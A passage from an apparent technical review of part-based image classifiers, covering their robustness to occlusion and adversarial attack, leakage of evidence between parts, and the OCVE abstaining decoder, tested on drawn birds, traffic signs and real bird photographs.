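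The part model is better in every row, but 63.0% is a poor result for a choice between people and vehicles, where random guessing would get 50%. The part labels also helped less directly than the paper's title suggests. When the team trained the same design on PartImageNet without them, accuracy under attack was 39.9%, about the same as with them, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.5% to 78.1%.

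Successful attacks mostly left the shapes of the parts intact but changed their labels, often over most of the object. A decoder that counts parts would then receive several wrong parts at once, as it does from the photographed bicycle.

Gains under ordinary corruptions were smaller. Across 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, the part model scored 85.8% and ResNet-50 scored 82.3%. When the team put objects on backgrounds taken from other classes, the part model scored 65.1% and ResNet-50 scored 58.6%. Most of these changes degrade the whole image or alter the background but leave every part of the object in view, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car.

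### Where robustness stands in 2026

All of these designs date from 2017 to 2022, and the networks they outperformed are small by current standards. Part labels have since become available for far more classes, but the gains from using them have been modest. In PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict part outlines as a side task on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 38.1% to 39.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 67.1% to 67.8%. The attacks could change images half as much as those in the test by Sitawarin and colleagues.

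This network discards its part layers after training, so in operation it outputs no parts that a decoder or a person could check. Li and colleagues also tried a two-stage model that keeps these layers, and it scored 38.7% under attack. Keeping the parts visible therefore barely reduced accuracy, but the model had 61 million parameters instead of 26 million. They also warn that the published robustness of the older ROCK model may be too high, because its final step interferes with the usual way of searching for attacks.

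Another line of work uses part-prototype models, which compare regions of an image with typical examples learned in training so that a person can see which examples led to the answer. In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that models relying on small fixed patches weaken under occlusion because their decisions depend on a few distinctive spots. Their model, PCMNet, learns larger regions without part labels, and they report that it handles occluded images of birds and cars better. But its final step also uses features from outside those regions, so the regions do not explain the whole decision.

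Large pretrained models have not closed the accuracy gap on heavily covered objects. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, fine-tuned DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pretrained on a huge image collection, to distinguish 196 types of car. Its accuracy fell as they covered more of the car, and fell faster with foliage or rubble than with plain grey patches of the same area. Part of the loss therefore comes from the covering's appearance, which draws the network's attention away from the car.

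Their remedy, which resembles an occluder model, marks regions that look unlike any part of a car, paints them grey, and passes the image to a version of the classifier trained for that amount of covering. Averaged over all levels of covering, accuracy was about 24 points higher than with training on uncovered cars. But the step that finds the occluder gets worse as the occluder grows. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 94 when rubble covered 20% of the image and 58 when it covered 80%.

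*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, on 18 classes of vehicle. The larger model in each family kept more of its accuracy than the smaller one. All four models compared lost more accuracy when simulated snow and rain were scattered over the image than when solid bars or blocks covered parts of it. Occluded PASCAL3D+ contains only boxes and pasted objects, so testing on it would not have revealed this difference.

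Heavy covering is still hard for models in other recent tests. In *PRISM* (2026), every model, including the paper's own new design, lost accuracy on ImageNet pictures with large areas masked. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) uses Occluded PASCAL3D+ for a different task, estimating which way an object is facing. Its method does best with up to 40% of the object covered but falls behind its rivals at 60–80%.

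Neither the DINOv2 study nor the CLIP study included a CompositionalNet, so their results don't show which approach would perform better on the same images. The CLIP models have 90 to 632 million parameters, far fewer than the largest multimodal models now in use, which may perform better.

### From pasted occluders to real streets

Pasted occluders are useful for training. ResNeXt's accuracy on heavily covered COCO vehicles rose from 75.3% to 89.0% after it trained on COCO vehicles with pasted occluders. Further training on uncovered COCO vehicles alone had not improved it.

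Pasted occluders are less reliable for measuring performance. With identical training, VGG-16 beat ResNeXt on heavily covered vehicles when the occluders were pasted (62.2% against 55.9%) but lost when they were real (60.3% against 75.3%). The order also reversed at 40–60% covering, where there are 306 real images. A developer choosing between the two networks on the artificial test would have picked the one that did worse on real occluders. Applying the same correction to both scores would not have helped, because the real images were slightly harder for VGG-16 and much easier for ResNeXt.

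One likely reason is the position of the occluder. In the 2019 experiments, Kortylewski and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with occluders only in the right half of the image. It classified 97% of digits correctly when the occluder was on the right, but only 72–76% when it was on the left. On a street, parked cars and barriers mostly hide the lower part of whatever is behind them. A test with randomly placed occluders gives too little weight to the positions that are common on the road.

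The choice of occluder also matters. The pasted objects never belonged to the classes that the system had to tell apart, but in traffic, cars hide other cars and pedestrians hide other pedestrians. This is the parked-motorbike problem again, and an occluder model learned from pictures without vehicles is least likely to help with it.

As in the roadside tests, the classification images were already cropped around the vehicle. In separate detection tests, Faster R-CNN missed many heavily covered vehicles, even after training with masked patches.

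In a safety case, pasted occluders are best used to find weaknesses early, for instance by covering each part in turn to see which loss changes the classifier's answer. The failure rate has to be measured on images of real occlusion, recorded where the system will operate, and 73 images are far too few. Even a classifier that got all 73 right could have a true error rate of about 4%. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 heavily covered vehicles, at the usual 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 independent examples with no errors.

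## Whether a reported part was read from that part of the image

The tests on covered vehicles measured only whether the classifier named the right class. A safety argument built on parts also assumes that when the system reports a wheel, the evidence came from the wheel's own pixels. A network can instead infer the wheel from the frame and handlebars, and a reviewer who checks the picture will still usually find a wheel there. The error shows only when some of the usual parts aren't visible, for example because something hides the wheel.

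An inferred part leads the decoder to count the same evidence twice, as the number plate located from the windscreen did. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a bicycle and a motorbike, a coat hides the saddle, but the network reports it anyway because it has seen the wheel. The decoder still favours the bicycle by 12 to 1, although the wheel alone supports only 6 to 1. If the network has misread the wheel, its reports of the wheel and the saddle are both wrong.

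### How the rest of the bicycle gets into the wheel's features

A vision transformer, the type of network behind many current image systems, cuts the image into small patches and describes each with a list of numbers, its features. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch's features with a weighted mixture of the features of all patches. After a few layers, the features of a patch on the wheel can also describe the frame, the rider and the road. A convolutional network mixes only neighbouring positions in each layer, but after many layers a single feature can still depend on most of the image.

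Many part-based designs run such a network on the whole image and then collect the features that lie inside a part's outline. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) calls this late masking. Even with a precise outline, late masking cannot keep out information from elsewhere in the image. Early masking applies the outline to the image itself, so the network never receives the rest. Late masking is still common. For example, *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) ties each of 293 bird attributes to one body part, but reads them from the features of DINOv3, a transformer that has already processed the whole image.

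Concept bottleneck models provided early evidence that a reported part may not be read from that part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of birds in photographs. Hiding the part a concept describes changed the concept's prediction by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. In one example, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 images of familiar birds with one feature altered, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new feature 94% of the time, while the best concept model did so 45.7% of the time.

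### Measuring leakage between parts

These results do not show whether the fault lies in the concept models or in the features they start from. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested the features directly, using nine pretrained networks and two sets of photographs. CUB has 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, with 248 attributes, each belonging to one of seven body regions. CelebA has 202,599 pictures of faces, with 32 attributes, each belonging to one of eight regions, such as the eyes, the mouth or a hat.

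An automatic method first divided each bird or face into parts. For each part, the team averaged the network's features inside the outline and trained a simple linear classifier to predict every attribute from them, including attributes of other parts. The wing's features therefore had to predict the colour of the beak as well as that of the wing. The part specificity of a region g is

PS(g) = mean of mAP(k, g) over the parts k that cover g − mean of mAP(k, g) over all other parts

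where mAP(k, g) is the mean average precision, from 0 to 1, with which part k's features predict the attributes of region g. The overall score is the average over all regions. If wing features predict wing attributes with a precision of 0.36 and the other parts manage 0.33 on average, the wing's part specificity is 0.03.

| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
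|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | not tested | 0.056 | not tested |
| SAM | 0.017 | not tested | 0.094 | not tested |

With late masking, features from the wrong part predict an attribute almost as well as features from the right one. The gap is less than 5 points on birds and less than 10 on faces, even for SelfPatch, which is designed to keep features local.

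A small gap can also arise without leakage, because the parts of an animal are correlated. If birds with black heads tend to have black wings, a network can predict wing colour fairly well from the head alone. Early masking controls for this by keeping the same networks and outlines but passing each part through the network alone, so the wrong part can help only through real correlation. On faces the gap widens to about 0.25, which means leakage had hidden most of the difference between parts. On birds it widens much less, probably because the colours of their parts are more strongly correlated.

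The control is imperfect because most of these networks were trained on largely complete images, and a lone nose is unlike those images. MAE, which is trained to fill in images with most patches removed, shows the smallest change on both sets. But its score on faces still rises fourfold, so the mismatch with training images is unlikely to explain the main result.

Part specificity does not suit chest X-rays, where the same finding can appear in different places. For these, Aniraj and colleagues took the part whose features most strongly indicated a finding and checked whether it touched the area radiologists had outlined. They call the share of images that pass this check the most predictive part overlap. The images came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, some of which have these outlines.

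For RAD-DINO, a network made for chest X-rays, the overlap was 53% with late masking and 62% with early masking. More than half of that increase comes from one of the ten findings, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), where the overlap rose from 40% to 90%. All the published pneumothorax scores are multiples of 10%, so they may come from as few as ten images. For lung lesions, the overlap fell from 43% to 36%. The X-ray evidence for leakage is therefore much weaker than the evidence from faces.

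### Reading each part alone

The proposed remedy has two stages. The first looks at the whole image and outlines the parts. The second is another transformer that processes each part separately, with self-attention changed to

softmax(QKᵀ / √D + M) V

QKᵀ / √D scores how much each patch should draw on every other patch, and V holds the features to be mixed. M adds 0 to the score for two patches in the same part and minus infinity for two patches in different parts. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to the power of minus infinity is zero, so features from different parts are not mixed.

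Strict outlines make the first stage hard to train. The second stage receives only the patches inside an outline, so its training corrections can show that one of those patches is useless but not that a patch outside would help. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compute the answer with strict outlines and the training corrections with graded ones. Part specificity was 0.056 on birds and 0.167 on faces, compared with 0.035 and 0.017 for a single-stage model.

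On X-rays, the overlap with the radiologist's outline rose from 58% to 76%. The overlap was only 56% when the team also used strict outlines for the corrections, which isolates the parts just as completely. Some of the gain may come from size, because the graded corrections produce larger parts that cover both lungs, and a larger part is more likely to touch the radiologist's outline.

The second stage cuts the speed from 310 to 143 images a second on one graphics card. Isolation also lowers accuracy, as the middle column of this table shows.

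| Images and measure | Single stage | Isolated parts only | Whole-image and isolated scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mean average precision | 34.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Faces, mean average precision | 72.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC (50 is guessing) | 87.6 | 81.0 | 88.4 |

Aniraj and colleagues take the last column as evidence that users can have both accuracy and faithful explanations. However, the combined scores include predictions from the whole image, which reintroduces the leakage. An assurance case could cite the 76% overlap for the isolated scores or the 88.4 for the combined scores, but not both for the same output.

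The loss of accuracy may also depend on the design. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) introduces IsoPartFormer, a classifier that encodes each part alone. It was 0.7 to 3.2 points less accurate than the same model with full attention at identifying birds, aircraft and cars. The gap is this size partly because IsoPartFormer also examines parts in pairs and credits the result to the pair. A decoder that counts parts could not count the pair scores as extra independent findings, because they draw on the same pixels.

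Tomczyk and colleagues also devised a check for finished classifiers. They covered one part of a bird at a time with a plain colour, a blur or noise, and measured how much of the evidence credited to that part remained. In five existing part-based classifiers, 62% to 108% remained, so the evidence sometimes grew after the part was covered. In IsoPartFormer, 6% to 19% remained, all of it from the covered area. Leakage can also affect the final decision. On birds with new combinations of parts, Ngo and colleagues found that 13.8% of accepted answers were wrong with late masking, compared with 0.4% with separate crops.

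### Finding the right region

Early masking guarantees which region a reading came from, but that region may be the wrong one. The first stage has to outline the region, and it often needs context to do so. For example, a dark round patch is probably a wheel if it is on a car. If the first stage outlines a shadow under a car, the second stage's reading will come from the shadow.

The outlines can also carry information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when a selector and a classifier are trained together, the selector can encode the class in its choice of pixels to pass on, even if it passes on only one. Aniraj and colleagues add training terms that favour coherent, consistently placed parts, which restricts this encoding but does not rule it out. It is safer to train the part detector separately, on outlines drawn by people, and to train the reader to reject regions that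 do not contain the part.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) limited each concept score to a small patch of the image, but did not require the score for the tail to come from the tail. Scores for the body, wings and tail were often read from the head. The usual training labels encourage this because they give every photograph of a species the same attributes, whether or not the part is visible. They agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Training on them rewards a model for reporting hidden parts, so a safety-critical system needs labels that record which parts are visible in each image.

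### When context helps

Removing context can make a half-hidden object harder to recognise. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) concludes that surroundings can improve detection where occlusion leaves too little local detail. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025), King, Leeds and colleagues trained a separate detector for each type of household scene. The share of partly hidden groceries recognised rose from 70.3% to 85.5%, though on a small collection of 500 images and ten products.

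Their other method illustrates the danger. It multiplies the detector's score for each product by how common that product is in the scene:

score = P(object | image region) × P(object | scene)

The data contain no cartons of orange juice in cupboards, so the second factor is zero for them. As published, the formula can never recognise such a carton, however clearly visible it is. A pedestrian on a motorway is a similar case, rare in the training data and important to recognise.

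Context can also make a detector report objects in empty places. Kortylewski and colleagues note that this happens because the detector has to lower its threshold to find heavily covered objects, which gives context more influence. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) therefore models the object and its context separately, so that engineers can set how much influence the context has.

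High average accuracy can hide this dependence. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers that detect pneumothorax in X-rays, where a classifier can use a visible chest drain to predict the condition. With late masking, the AUROC was 92.6 on average but 48.1 on the hardest group of images, slightly worse than guessing. Early masking raised the AUROC on the hardest group to 65.9, with an average of 92.1. Patients usually get a drain after diagnosis, so a classifier that relies on drains is least useful for patients who still need a diagnosis.

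Raman and colleagues accept that correlated features can make a concept prediction more accurate, but they object that the prediction then no longer indicates whether the concept is present. A system can avoid this conflict by producing two separate outputs. A whole-image classifier can use the rider's posture and the cycle lane to classify the object as probably a bicycle. The part list should contain only what the system read from each part's own pixels, so a saddle hidden under a coat should be listed as unseen, even if it is certain that the bicycle has one.

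An assessor can test the part list by painting over each part in turn, which should change that part's entry to "unseen". Painting over everything else while keeping the part's outline fixed should leave the entry unchanged.

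## A classifier that names a class only when the visible parts exclude every rival

A system with a trustworthy part list still needs a rule for deciding which class to name, if any. OCVE (ontology-coded verifiable explanations), a system by Ngo and colleagues, names a class only if the parts it could read rule out every other class in the table. It worked very well on computer-drawn birds and badly on real traffic signs.

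### From crops to a class

OCVE's part detector marks where each kind of part lies but does not identify the variant. The system crops the image to each detected part and paints everything outside the part's outline grey. It then passes the crop to a reader trained for that kind of part, so the beak reader never receives the wing.

The system records a part as unseen if the detector marks fewer than 15 pixels of it or the reader's confidence falls below a threshold. Ngo and colleagues set each threshold to discard the least confident 1% of correct readings on validation images.

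The decoder then compares the readings with the table and abstains if several classes fit them or if none does.

The detector processes the whole image, so its outline of one part could still contain information about the others. To check this, Ngo and colleagues trained a network to guess a bird's other parts from the outline of a single part. The network did no better than guessing from how often the variants occur together.

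### A table worked by hand

This invented table describes four two-wheelers.

| Class | Wheels | Foot supports | Seat | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Thin | Pedals | Saddle | Handlebars |
| Cargo bicycle | Thin | Pedals | Saddle | Cargo box |
| Moped | Thick | Pedals | Bench | Handlebars |
| Motorbike | Thick | Pegs | Bench | Windscreen |

Suppose a moped is in full view and the system detects thick wheels, pedals, a bench seat and handlebars. The wheels and the seat each rule out both kinds of bicycle, and the pedals and the handlebars each rule out the motorbike. Only the moped remains, so the decoder names it.

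If the rider's coat hides the pedals, the handlebars still rule out the motorbike, so the decoder still answers "moped". If a parcel then hides the handlebars too, the remaining visible parts, thick wheels and a bench, fit both the moped and the motorbike, so the decoder abstains.

Checking the parts against the table also catches some mistakes. If the reader takes the moped's handlebars for a windscreen while everything is in view, it reports thick wheels, pedals, a bench and a windscreen. No row of the table has that combination, so the decoder abstains. But if the coat hides the pedals, the same mistake leaves thick wheels, a bench and a windscreen, which fit only the motorbike. The decoder then wrongly answers "motorbike", because the pedals that would have ruled it out are hidden.

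### How many misreads a wrong answer needs

Ngo and colleagues measure this protection with the evidence distance, d. For each rival of the named class, count the readings that contradict the rival's row:

d = the smallest of these counts over all rivals

When the whole moped is visible, two readings contradict the bicycle, three contradict the cargo bicycle and two contradict the motorbike, so d, the smallest of these counts, is 2. When the pedals are hidden, only the handlebar reading contradicts the motorbike, so d falls to 1.

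If the table is correct, the decoder can name the wrong class only when there are at least d misreads. In that case the true class is one of the rivals, so at least d readings contradict its row. The object has the parts in that row, so each of those readings is a misread. This holds whether or not the misreads have a common cause.

Turning the count into a probability does require independence. Suppose the system reads m parts and misreads each with probability at most ε, independently of the others. Any particular d readings are then all wrong with probability at most εᵈ, and there are C(m, d) ways to choose them. So

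P(wrong answer with evidence distance of at least d) ≤ C(m, d) × εᵈ

With five parts and a 2% misread rate, the bound is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for d = 1 and 10 × 0.02² = 0.004 for d = 2. A second contradicting part makes the bound 25 times smaller.

The 0.004 bound is a share of all images, including those the system does not answer. If only 5% of images produce an answer with d of at least 2, up to 8% of those answers could be wrong without exceeding the bound. Misreads with a common cause can also easily exceed it. If glare spoils two readings together in one image out of 200, glare alone produces double misreads at a rate of 0.005.

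The true class also has to be in the table. The table above has no row for a tricycle, so the decoder may call one a bicycle if its third wheel is out of view. Some classes can never reach d = 2, however accurate the readers are. A bicycle and a cargo bicycle, for example, differ only at the front, so one misread there is enough to confuse them. An engineer could add a part that separates them, such as the length of the frame.

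Short explanations also reduce this protection. Pedals and a bench are enough to identify the moped, but if an explanation shows the user only those two parts and either was misdetected, no other listed part would reveal the error. Ngo and colleagues conclude that an explanation should keep spare evidence rather than be as short as possible.

### Birds with new combinations of parts

The main test uses *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a set of computer-drawn birds created to study explanations of image classifiers. The available parts are four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings, which give 2,592 possible birds. Fifty of these serve as classes. The software that draws the birds also defines the classes, so the class-part table is correct by construction.

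Ngo and colleagues held out ten classes from training in each of three rounds. Every beak, tail and wing of the held-out birds appeared in training on other birds, so the table was the only source of information about the ten new combinations of parts.

They compared OCVE with several other ways of reading the parts, all using the same table. The joint concept model is a single network that reads all five parts from the whole image, while the full-image readers are five separate networks that each read one part from the whole image. The prototype model compares image features with a learned example of each part variant. The results table gives certified risk, with coverage in brackets. Certified risk is the share of wrong answers among images where the decoder found exactly one matching class.

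| System | Trained with labels for every part | Trained with labels for visible parts only |
|---|---|---|
| OCVE | not tested | 0.4% (52%) |
| Full-image readers | 33.0% (32%) | 5.6% (49%) |
| Late masking | not tested | 13.8% (37%) |
| Prototype model | 79.4% (29%) | 39.7% (34%) |
| Joint concept model | 93.3% (46%) | 60.1% (36%) |

OCVE gave 14 wrong answers out of 3,274. The joint concept model identifies at least 94% of each kind of part correctly on familiar birds, but only 26% of tails on new ones. It has learned which tails usually go with which beaks and wings, so on a new bird it predicts the tail of a familiar one. The resulting list of parts is complete and matches a row in the table, so the decoder accepts it.

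To measure such shortcuts, Ngo and colleagues covered one part, i, and checked whether the reading of another part, j, changed. Take the variant of j that most often accompanied this i in training, and keep only birds that have a different one. The shortcut index is

λ = P(system reports the usual companion, i visible) − P(system reports the usual companion, i covered)

averaged over all pairs of parts. It was 0.055 for the joint model and −0.004 for OCVE. With both parts visible, the joint model wrongly reported the usual companion in 12–16% of these cases, and OCVE did so in 0.1–0.3%.

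A low λ does not show that a reader is safe. The full-image readers trained on visible parts have a λ of at most 0.008, yet their certified risk is 11 times OCVE's. Ngo and colleagues could not establish why. The image region that most influenced these readers lay on the correct part 30% of the time when they were wrong and 86% of the time when they were right, but an uncertain reading can also produce this pattern.

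Strict outlines did not matter much. A square crop three times the size of the part contains 2.7 other parts on average, yet certified risk with such crops was only 0.8%. A single network that processed the five masked crops one at a time had a certified risk of 0.9%. The low risk seems to come from giving the network a small window around each part.

More varied training data helped less. Raman and colleagues recommend training on diverse combinations of concepts so that a model can learn to tell the concepts apart. When Ngo and colleagues swapped parts between birds in the training set, the joint model's risk fell only to 71%.

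The choice of labels affects even models that use only a small window of the image. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, a local model found only 18% of body attributes near the body when trained with class-level labels, compared with 46% when trained with labels made for each photograph.

Part of OCVE's advantage comes from mixing new and familiar classes in one table. When the decoder could choose only among the ten new classes, the full-image readers trained on visible parts had a risk of 1.2%, and OCVE had a risk of 0.36%. So most of the readers' errors in the main test probably came from mistaking new birds for familiar ones. A deployed system can't avoid the risk of such confusion, because new objects aren't identified in advance.

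The decoder also made a large difference. Ngo and colleagues kept OCVE's readings but accepted a class whenever at least two parts agreed with it, without checking that the parts excluded every rival. Coverage rose to 79%, but risk rose from 0.5% to 15.4%. More than half of the answers supported by only two parts were wrong. When they kept only the best-supported answers, to match OCVE's coverage, the risk was still 3.7%, so counting agreeing parts is a poor substitute for checking the rivals.

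The evidence for d itself is weaker. OCVE made 22 errors in 3,529 answers with d = 1 and none in 1,195 answers with a larger d. However, images with a larger d usually show more parts, which makes them easier in other ways. Among images with the same number of readings, the difference was no longer statistically significant. If misreads were independent, only 0.4 errors would be expected in the 1,195 answers, so finding none barely tests the bound.

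OCVE named no class for nearly half of the images, mostly because the visible parts fit more than one class. About 40% of the test images lack at least one part, and even perfect readers could identify a single class in only 28% of those. Allowing the decoder to return up to three classes raised coverage to 70%, and only 0.6% of the returned sets omitted the true class.

### Covering the part that decides

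Ngo and colleagues also tested whether the systems abstain when they should. They selected images of new birds in which the visible parts identified one class, then painted over a part so that the remaining parts fit at least two classes. Naming one class for these edited images is unjustified, even if the answer is right.

OCVE still named a single class in 2.3% of cases, compared with 15.5% for the prototype model and 17% for late masking. The joint concept model named a single class in 31% of cases when it used a confidence threshold and in 60% when it used the table.

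The full-image readers trained on visible parts are an exception. They named a class in 30.5% of cases when they used the table but in only 2.0% when they used a confidence threshold, slightly less often than OCVE. That threshold was so strict that they answered only 19% of the uncovered images of new birds. A low rate of unjustified answers therefore means little unless we also know what share of ordinary images the classifier answers.

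This test also showed a drawback of wider crops that did not appear in the main test. Ngo and colleagues trained readers on images in which everything outside a square window was grey. The system committed in 15.0% of cases when the window was three times the size of the part, compared with 6.4% when it was the same size as the part. Certified risk was about 1% for both, so a designer who looked only at that figure would have had no reason to prefer the smaller window.

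The covering was a flat grey patch, which is probably easy for a detector to reject. A real object in front of a part may look like another variant of that part. If a motorbike's windscreen covers a moped's handlebars, the detector should report the handlebars as unseen, but it may well report a windscreen because one is visible there.

### Traffic signs

The next test used photographs from the Mapillary traffic sign collection. The table describes each sign by its shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text. One reader identified the shape and colours from the sign with its centre blanked out. Another identified the pictogram and text from the centre alone, in greyscale. In each of three rounds, training left out 49 of the 244 sign codes, but every shape, colour, pictogram and text in those codes still appeared on other signs.

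On familiar codes, every system answered at least 94% of the time and was wrong about 1% of the time. On new codes, OCVE answered 32.5% of the time, and 67% of its answers were wrong. The joint concept model answered 42% of the time, and 99.8% of its answers were wrong, so neither system is safe.

Most of OCVE's errors came from the pictogram. The reader identified 97% of pictograms correctly on familiar codes and 38% on new ones. It misread 26% of pictograms with more than 259 training examples and at least 67% of the rarer ones.

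The corners of the crop also contained the slanted edges of triangular signs, so the reader could guess the pictogram from the shape of the frame. On upward-pointing triangles, 93.5% of the wrong pictograms had appeared in the same kind of frame during training, compared with 16% on circular signs. A round crop that excluded the border reduced the risk to 47%, and a larger network reduced it to 44%.

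Evidence distance was misleading for new signs. OCVE gave 29 answers about them with d = 2, and all were wrong. Of the 244 codes, 218 have a neighbour that differs in only one part, so a correct answer about a new sign can almost never reach d = 2. To reach d = 2, the system usually has to misread the sign as one of the 26 more distinctive codes. In 16 of the 29 cases, the same reader had misread both the pictogram and the text, so the two misreads were not independent.

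An assurance case that uses d should therefore report how often each class can reach a given distance, as well as the overall error rate at that distance. It also needs tests on rare parts and new combinations, because the 67% could not be predicted from the 1% risk on familiar signs.

### Errors in the class-part table

The traffic-sign test also shows how hard it is to write a correct table. Ngo and colleagues first generated one by rule from the signs' names, assuming the shapes and colours common in Europe. They then compared it with photographs and corrected 728 of the 2,000 entries. Many of the errors involved signs from other regions, such as the yellow diamond-shaped warning signs of the Americas and Australia.

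A wrong table entry can produce a wrong answer even if every reading is correct. Suppose the earlier table wrongly lists the bicycle's seat as "bench". When a bicycle is in full view, the decoder abstains because the saddle contradicts the bicycle row and the handlebars contradict the cargo bicycle row. If the handlebars are hidden, the thin wheels, pedals and saddle fit only the cargo bicycle row, so the decoder wrongly names the bicycle a cargo bicycle.

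To measure the effect, Ngo and colleagues replaced random entries in the bird table with wrong variants and left OCVE's readings unchanged.

| Wrong entries | Certified risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 38% |

One wrong entry in twenty makes the risk nearly nine times as high. The table therefore needs the same scrutiny as the networks, and rechecking whenever the system moves to another country or a manufacturer changes a design.

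A table can also lack a variant. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained concept models to sort drawings of robots by their parts. One set of concepts listed only six of the ten foot shapes in the test. With every listed concept set to its true value, the model still classified only 77% of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. None of the listed concepts described those feet, so correcting the concepts could not supply the missing information.

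### Familiar classes and perfect outlines

If training covers every class, a network can learn from the images anything the table would add. Ngo and colleagues confirmed this with the 50 bird classes, after adding noise to the images, blurring them or reducing their contrast. They compared the answers OCVE gave when d was at least 2 to the most confident answers of an ordinary whole-image network, at the same coverage.

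| Part outlines and training | OCVE wrong | Whole-image network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect outlines from the drawing software | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| Outlines from a trained detector | 19.7% | 2.3% |
| Trained detector, both systems retrained on altered images | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With perfect outlines, OCVE looked far more robust than the whole-image network, but no deployed system has perfect outlines. With a real detector, the whole-image network was more robust. The two systems performed about equally once both had trained on similarly altered images and OCVE's readers had trained on the detector's own outlines, but OCVE's accuracy on clean images was then 67.1%, compared with 73.5% for the whole-image network.

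Perfect outlines can also make results worse. When Ngo and colleagues gave the trained readers perfect outlines in the test on new combinations, the certified risk rose from 0.5% to 4.9%. The readers had learned from the detector's slightly inaccurate crops and misread small parts when the crops changed. Test results are relevant to an assurance case only if they come from the detector that the deployed system will use.

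### Real birds with the head covered

Photographs of real birds do not fit a table with one fixed variant per part, because plumage and visible details differ from bird to bird. Ngo and colleagues instead scored each species on many attributes, divided among five body regions: head, wing, body, tail and leg. A separate network decided which regions were visible. The system answered only if at least two regions were judged visible and leaving out any one of them did not change the predicted species. This rule tests whether the answer is stable, but not whether the visible regions exclude every rival.

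On uncovered birds from 50 species that were not in the training data, the stability rule answered 43% of the time, and 17.7% of its answers were wrong. When the prototype model answered equally often, 24.0% of its answers were wrong. When the system had to choose among all 200 species, it strongly favoured familiar ones. It answered about 20% of the time for birds of new species, and 74% of those answers were wrong. Adjusting the scores to offset this bias removed most of the problem, but OCVE's readers were then about as risky as the prototype model.

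Ngo and colleagues then painted over the head. The visibility network detected that the head was hidden in 82% of images, but even in those images, 41% of the stability rule's answers were wrong. The rule can fail this way because the wing, body and tail may all indicate one species even though another species differs from it only in the head.

A second rule checked for such rivals by filling in the hidden head with each rival's own attributes and abstaining if that rival then scored highest. The rule made little difference on uncovered birds, where the system answered on 40% of images and 17.3% of those answers were wrong. With the head covered, the system abstained on 98% of images. In nearly all the images it still answered, the visibility network had failed to detect that the head was hidden.

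The second rule behaves correctly for a safety function, since many birds can't be identified without the head. But its usefulness depends on how often the deciding part is hidden. A system that abstains on 98% of such images needs another component to take over. Using the prototype model's confidence to select headless birds gave a small set, 2.2% of the images, on which the model was wrong only 6.3% of the time. None of the region-based rules matched that.

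Isolating whole regions also allows shortcuts within them. The head reader predicts 112 attributes from one crop. On the altered birds of Bader and colleagues, it ranked the new head attribute above the species' usual one in only 33% of images. Splitting the head into five smaller regions, such as the bill and the throat, raised this to 42%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers on uncovered birds of new species from 18.6% to 14.9%.

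### Abstaining on uncertainty instead

OCVE reduces each reading to a variant or "unseen" and discards the remaining uncertainty. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, keep it. Their detector gives each concept k a probability pₖ of being present. A separately trained model, f, gives the probability of the outcome for every combination c of present (1) and absent (0) concepts. The safeguard averages over all combinations:

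P(outcome) = Σ f(c) × Π pₖ^cₖ × (1 − pₖ)^(1 − cₖ)

where the sum runs over combinations and the product over concepts. The system answers only if the result is above 1 − τ or below τ, where τ is a threshold that the engineer chooses.

Suppose a skin lesion has irregular blood vessels with probability 0.9 and dark dots with probability 0.6, and the chance of melanoma is 95% with both signs, 50% with one and 5% with neither. Treating both signs as present would give 95%. Averaging over all the combinations gives 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 73%, so with τ = 0.1 the system abstains.

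It can then ask a person about one of the signs. The safeguard selects the concept whose confirmation should change the result most:

gain = pₖ(1 − pₖ) × (result if present − result if absent)²

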